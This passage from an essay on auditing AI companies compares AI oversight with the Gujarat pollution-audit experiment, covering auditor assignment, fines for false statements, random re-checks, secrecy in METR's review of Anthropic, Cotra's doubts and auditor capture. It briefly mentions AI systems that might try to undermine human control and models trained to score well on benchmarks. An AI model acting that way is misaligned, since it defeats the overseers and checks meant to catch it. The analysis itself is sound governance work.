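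Assigning auditors addresses the conflict of interest most directly. Companies could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could choose the auditor and set the fee. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors need time to understand a complicated client, so assignments longer than a year may be better in some industries. Longer assignments would suit AI companies, whose training and monitoring systems are hard to understand quickly, but they would also give auditors more time to become friendly with the people they audit.

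Penalties for false statements are probably the cheapest change, since nobody has to check every answer. A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

$$qF>g$$

where *q* is the chance of being caught, *F* is the fine and *g* is what the company gains from the falsehood. With California's maximum of $1 million and a 10% chance of detection, the fine alone deters only falsehoods worth less than $100,000, which is little to a company that sells to large corporations. Lawsuits and bad publicity would raise the cost, but they too depend on someone finding out. Heavier fines could also encourage companies to write vaguely, because a statement that means little is hard to prove false.

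The changes work better together. Gujarat already had severe penalties for false audits before the experiment, but 29% of readings were still false reports of compliance because nobody was checking. Duflo and colleagues argue that back-checks alone would also have been a weak remedy, since an auditor known for leniency would still have attracted customers. An AI regulator with little money could combine penalties with random checks. If it re-ran one in five of the tests that companies report, as the colleges did with pollution readings, it would have a real chance of detecting each false result. This would cost much less than auditing everything.

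### Objections to outside audits

Of the objections to outside audits, cost is the easiest to assess with the evidence from Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per factory, including the factory's spending on cleaner equipment, and brought benefits of about $7,300. There is no similar estimate for AI. Auditing a large developer would cost far more, but so does developing its models, and the heaviest duties in the state laws apply only to large companies. A small developer might struggle to pay, which is an argument for a common fund with contributions based on revenue.

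Secrecy is harder to deal with. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR non-public evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is legitimate, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast, but the redactions leave the public unable to check METR's reasoning.

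As a compromise, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly how much is missing. An index could similarly give full credit for public evidence, less for evidence only an auditor has seen, and none for evidence nobody outside the company has seen.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that AI companies are ready for audits. An auditor needs a definite claim and an accepted way to verify it. Gujarat's auditors had legal limits for each pollutant and standard methods of measuring it, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing benchmarks. If auditors rely on private judgement in the meantime, other researchers can't learn from the evidence and develop better standards.

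Cotra's argument is strongest against an auditor certifying that a model is safe. It is weaker against audits of narrower facts that auditors can already check, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported, whether its monitoring covers the systems it claims to cover, and how many incidents it found. Transparency indexes already score similar things, so audits could make those scores more reliable even while the science of measuring safety is immature.

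An auditor may also become too close to the companies it audits, a problem economists call capture. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, conflicts of interest would probably force METR to withdraw.

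METR has criticized Anthropic's reports in public, which is evidence against its being captured. But it agreed in its May, October and November reviews that the risk was low. A lenient evaluator would reach that conclusion whatever the risk, but so would an honest one if the risk really was low, so the verdicts alone can't show whether METR is captured. Gujarat addressed this problem by checking the auditors as well as the factories. A regulator could give a second team, chosen by neither Anthropic nor METR, the same access to a random part of the evidence and compare its findings with METR's.
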